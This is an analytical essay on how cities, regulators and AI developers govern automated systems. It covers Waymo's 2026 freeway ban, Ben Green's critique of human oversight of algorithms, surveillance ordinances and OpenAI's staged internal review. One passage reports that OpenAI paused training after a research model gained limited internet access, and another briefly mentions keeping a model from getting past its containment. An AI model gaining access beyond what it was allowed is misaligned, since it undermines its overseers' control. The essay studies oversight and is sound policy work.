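Amsterdam's camera cars can take on new jobs without new hardware. People drive them around while software reads number plates and checks whether each parked car has paid. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the city also uses them to find stolen vehicles and study demand for parking. The city was considering using them to tax outdoor advertising and spot dumped rubbish too. The cars look the same whichever job they are doing, so a resident who sees one pass can't tell what its software is set to detect.

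Waymo's cars change even more often. In May 2026, several of them drove into freeway construction zones. According to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, July 2026), the company then carried out a six-week recall and updated the software to handle construction and emergency closures better. Any approval given in April would have been based on an earlier version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes a similar point about Waymo's safety record in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He thinks it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove, because the vehicles and software keep changing.

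A police department that buys a robot arm knows what it is adding, but with the most capable AI models, even the developer may not know what a new model can do until after training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentions "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety arguments for AI are less rigorous than those for aviation or nuclear power.

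So the claim about new abilities holds better for AI than for robots. But an update can repair a fault in every car at once, and requiring a city hearing for each update would delay repairs too.

### The operator's own account

Waymo publishes its own safety figures. Over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

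In this case outsiders don't have to rely only on the operator's account. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined roughly 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Crashes are easier to count than the uses of a robot inside an apartment because they happen in public and leave other people with damage and insurance claims.

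The result varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. A San Francisco official who relied on the overall figure would expect roughly twice the improvement the city got.

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that causes no collision. Waymo said the incidents that got its cars barred from California's freeways that November caused no injuries or collisions, so those incidents would not have appeared in any of these figures.

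Outsiders have much less evidence about a risk score or an unreleased model than about a robot, because no bystander sees it go wrong. OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. This suggests the company doesn't think its own account of a model should be enough either.

### Why Green distrusts human oversight

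Police often answer worries about autonomous machines by saying that a person stays in control, and many laws on government software rely on the same safeguard. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of individual decisions involving algorithms, as when a judge reads a defendant's risk score before deciding whether to release him. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

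Green's main objection is that people are bad at overseeing machines. They tend to defer to them, which psychologists call automation bias. They miss problems the machine doesn't flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate.

Officials who overrule the software often pick the wrong cases. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output doesn't reliably help, because an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

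Green thinks the difficulty comes partly from the arrangement itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that human oversight protects the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. Green says the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

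Even perfect oversight would not satisfy someone who objects to the system being used at all. If a woman doesn't want police to track her across the city, having an officer confirm that the software tracked the right person does not address her objection.

Green cites some evidence against his own view, an evaluation of the child welfare software in Allegheny County which found that staff overrode many of its errors. He also thinks some designs could help, such as asking officials for their own judgment before they see the machine's output. Most of the research he relies on concerns predictions and recommendations, and it may not apply to robots or to models that work through long tasks. Still, the mismatch between the machine's skill and the overseer's should get worse as AI improves.

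Most of this doesn't apply to an officer driving a bomb robot, because the robot makes no judgment for the officer to check. It does apply when software directs an officer's attention, as with plate readers and programs that pick out events in a patrol robot's video. Saying "a person is in control" is therefore a much better answer to concerns about a remotely operated robot than to concerns about the alerts that robots and cameras increasingly produce.

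### Green's two-stage proposal

Green wants to replace this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight," a two-stage process that an agency would have to complete before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It checks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it is so harmful that no improvement in accuracy would make it acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much the decision depends on human discretion and how far rigorous tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

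| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show by experiment that they can. Green suggests first testing ordinary people in a laboratory, then testing the officials who would use the system, and monitoring what happens after adoption. He found no existing policy that required such tests in advance.

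Green's scheme could be applied to New York's police drones, whose software can follow a vehicle during a chase while a pilot supervises. Following a car takes little discretion, but deciding whether the chase is worth the danger takes a lot, so under the scheme people should keep making that decision. Before the first flight, police would also have to test whether a pilot notices when the software has switched to the wrong car, which New York's disclosure rules don't require.

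In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it. For cities, Green's model is surveillance ordinances, particularly the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. Under that ordinance, a department submits a report on the proposed use and its effects, and the council discusses it at a public meeting and then approves or rejects it. State and federal agencies could use a notice and comment procedure instead.

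The cities' record gives some reason to doubt the second stage, since councils with surveillance ordinances seldom rejected anything and relied largely on what the police told them. If Pandey and Saxena are right that agencies keep only the objections they can absorb, a comment period without the power to refuse would add little.

But councils mostly had nothing like Green's experiments to read. They voted on descriptions of what a machine was for. A council that could see how often officers failed to catch the machine's mistakes would have a better reason to say no. However, an experiment takes far more work than an impact report, and San Diego already had a backlog of those reports. Green limits the full process to high-stakes uses, which would help, but somebody still has to decide which uses are high-stakes. Seattle's staff didn't recognise the machine learning in their own tools, so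 an agency should probably not make that decision alone.

### Controls that might transfer

Consent before use is the easiest control to apply to AI that a government buys. A council can require a vote before an agency signs a contract, starts a free trial or switches on a new feature in software it already has. Covering new features matters most, because a rule tied to purchases would miss them.

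Requiring a new review when a technology's function changes is harder to apply to AI systems. New York's test of whether technologies differ in function works tolerably well for a camera and a walking robot, but a general-purpose model can draft a letter, translate a witness statement or search a database without any change to the product. A better trigger might be a change in what the agency allows the model to do. If a council approved a model for drafting reports, the agency would need a new vote before it let the same model search police records or send messages by itself.

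Giving an auditor access to records should also work well for AI systems. Under the New York City Council's 2025 amendment, police may keep a product's name from the public if revealing it would endanger people or an investigation, but they may not keep it from the investigation commissioner. The commissioner can then say publicly whether police withheld a name improperly. AI companies also cite security, along with trade secrets, as reasons for withholding information. Under a similar arrangement, they could still keep information from the public for these reasons, but an auditor would judge whether the reasons were valid.

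The auditor also needs records. New York's police keep no video from their ground robots, whereas an AI system can cheaply save every request and answer. But these records may contain private information, so a city would have to limit who could see them. The city would also need people who understood them. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, and concluded that cities need more capacity to develop and run it responsibly.

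A council can list the uses of a general-purpose model that it permits to one department and forbid the rest, even though nobody could list every possible use. Such a list could have kept San Diego's police from using streetlight cameras in investigations without a vote. But it binds only the department and doesn't stop the supplier from selling the same product to somebody else.

Approval that expires seems the most useful of these controls for AI, because the version a council approved may no longer be the one in use. The yearly votes under AB 481 are similar, though San Francisco's unanimous renewals suggest that approval can become a habit. Approval can also become unavoidable, because automation can erode people's skills, as Green notes, and an agency with no one left who can do the work by hand will find it hard to give up the software. A council could reduce that risk by requiring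 the agency to keep a workable alternative.

### Where robots are a poor guide

The most serious objection to the analogy is that people steer most police robots, so human decisions caused most of the disputes. A council could influence those decisions because it can give orders to a police department, and a court can enforce those orders. The K5's accidents are the closest these cases come to a machine doing something nobody intended, and avoiding a small child or a flight of steps is a simple problem compared with keeping a model from getting past its containment.

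The robot disputes test control over the police, so they are not evidence that voting can control an autonomous machine. They are relevant to AI because an institution still decides whether to deploy a system, what it may connect to and when to stop using it. A council may be able to influence those decisions even if it can't influence the machine.

A robot is also easy to see and count. Wichita's council could buy one robot dog instead of two, but an agency can copy software to every desk, so there is no equivalent compromise. A video helped to get rid of New York's first robot dog. Publicity would probably do less to limit the use of risk-scoring software, because a risk score can't be filmed and the people it's applied to may never learn that it was used.

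Finally, the leading AI developers are private companies outside any city's control. A city can keep an AI model off its own computers, just as it can keep drones out of its police department, but its residents will still use the model on their phones and the company will still train the next one. Cities already had this problem with private patrol robots, but they could at least require a permit for a robot to use the pavement. Companies don't need the pavement to train a model, so cities can't use those permits to control training.

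Given these objections, the cities' controls suit AI that a government uses on its residents, but they would work for a private company's AI only if a regulator had power over that company.

### Waymo and the power to change a permit

California has such a regulator for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

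On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar the company from freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, despite restrictions and corrections after similar incidents on 18 May. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

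California's DMV did several things that city councils had found difficult. It acted before anyone was hurt, barred only freeway driving and left the cars on city streets, and required Waymo to prove that the problem was solved. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where California's order had no force.

The control looks less impressive in light of what happened in May. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide then too, updated its software and gradually brought the rides back from late July. Less than four months later, its cars were in another construction zone. Either the test for returning was too easy or the cars met a situation that the test did not include. Either way, the permit gave the regulator a second chance to address the problem.

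Waymo can reply that the bar might make people less safe. If its cars cause far fewer injuries, some passengers who switch to human drivers will be worse off. This objection is serious, but the published figures don't settle it, because they cover all of Waymo's driving and the company had sold freeway rides for only a few months of that period. Reimer thinks robotaxis must in any case be far safer than human drivers to expand.

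Waymo's cars do not operate entirely on their own. Remote staff can help a car that runs into trouble, which is why Reimer says, "It is not autonomous driving." He prefers the term "highly automated".

The decision was not very democratic either. State agency officials made it without a council vote or public hearing, and the DMV announced it on 17 November, six days after it took effect, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The need for speed and expertise may justify this in an emergency. But this control differs from the one in Oakland or Minneapolis, so its success is not evidence that elected councils should approve technology themselves.

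### OpenAI and review without an outside vote

OpenAI has a process that looks a little like a surveillance ordinance. During research, the company keeps a model in isolated computer systems called sandboxes. When staff begin using the model, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. When the company releases the model to the public, it adds protection against misuse. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

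OpenAI wants the paperwork to start even earlier. In September 2026 it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before developers continue certain kinds of advanced training. It would like these documents to become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. It calls this an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have reached that standard.

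This arrangement is better than what the cities had in two respects. The review begins while the company is still building the system, whereas councils usually saw a finished robot. The reviewers can also examine the model itself, unlike Oakland's volunteers, who had to ask police for emails. The company has also acted on its own concerns, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

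But OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume, and it can rewrite the procedure, just as New York's police can rewrite their ban on arming robots. Good internal rules may work for years, and the people who write them may be sincere. But the rules are tested when a review would delay a valuable product, and outsiders can't see how the company weighs the review against the product.

| | Police robot under AB 481 | Waymo in California | OpenAI's models |
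|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves use | Elected local body | State regulator | The company |
| Can that process let an outsider stop it? | Yes, by vote | Yes, by changing the permit | No |
| When the next review comes | Every year | When Waymo shows it has fixed the problem | Before each new stage |
| Main source of evidence | Police | Waymo, regulators and outside crash studies | The company |

The public evaluations that OpenAI proposes would improve the last row, but they would not change the second row unless the evaluator could also block a release.

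A city council would be a poor choice to hold that power because it would have to judge a model that people use all over the world. A regulator like the DMV, that has technical staff and can withdraw a permit, seems more suitable, and a legislature could write the regulator's standards in public.

### Federal and state override

Members of Congress now disagree about whether such a regulator should add to state and local rules or replace them. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. The higher law can set a floor, which lets lower governments adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. AB 481 sets a floor for cities, while the main federal proposals on AI would set a ceiling, at least for a time.

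On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

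In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Both are among dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. No general override appears to have become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though the results could lead to a federal standard.

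Under the Senate draft, states would give up their own rules in exchange for a national regulator that could reject a model. No city or state can do that effectively for a product used everywhere. The House draft's audits would produce information, but if the auditors couldn't act on it, the result would be closer to New York's disclosure rule. Even if the freeze ended on schedule, it would last three years, which is a long time in AI.

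Neither bargain would necessarily affect the rules for police robots. The House draft is aimed at state laws on AI development, and a city that declines to buy a drone is not regulating AI development. A broadly worded override could still create legal problems for ordinances that set conditions on AI products, and a supplier's lawyers would have reason to argue that it applies to them.

States are the more immediate threat to city rules, because a state legislature can generally override a local ordinance without waiting for Congress. It is unclear whether any state has done this to a city's rules on AI. A legislature that wanted uniform rules for companies could still let cities decide what their own departments use, and it would help if the law said so.
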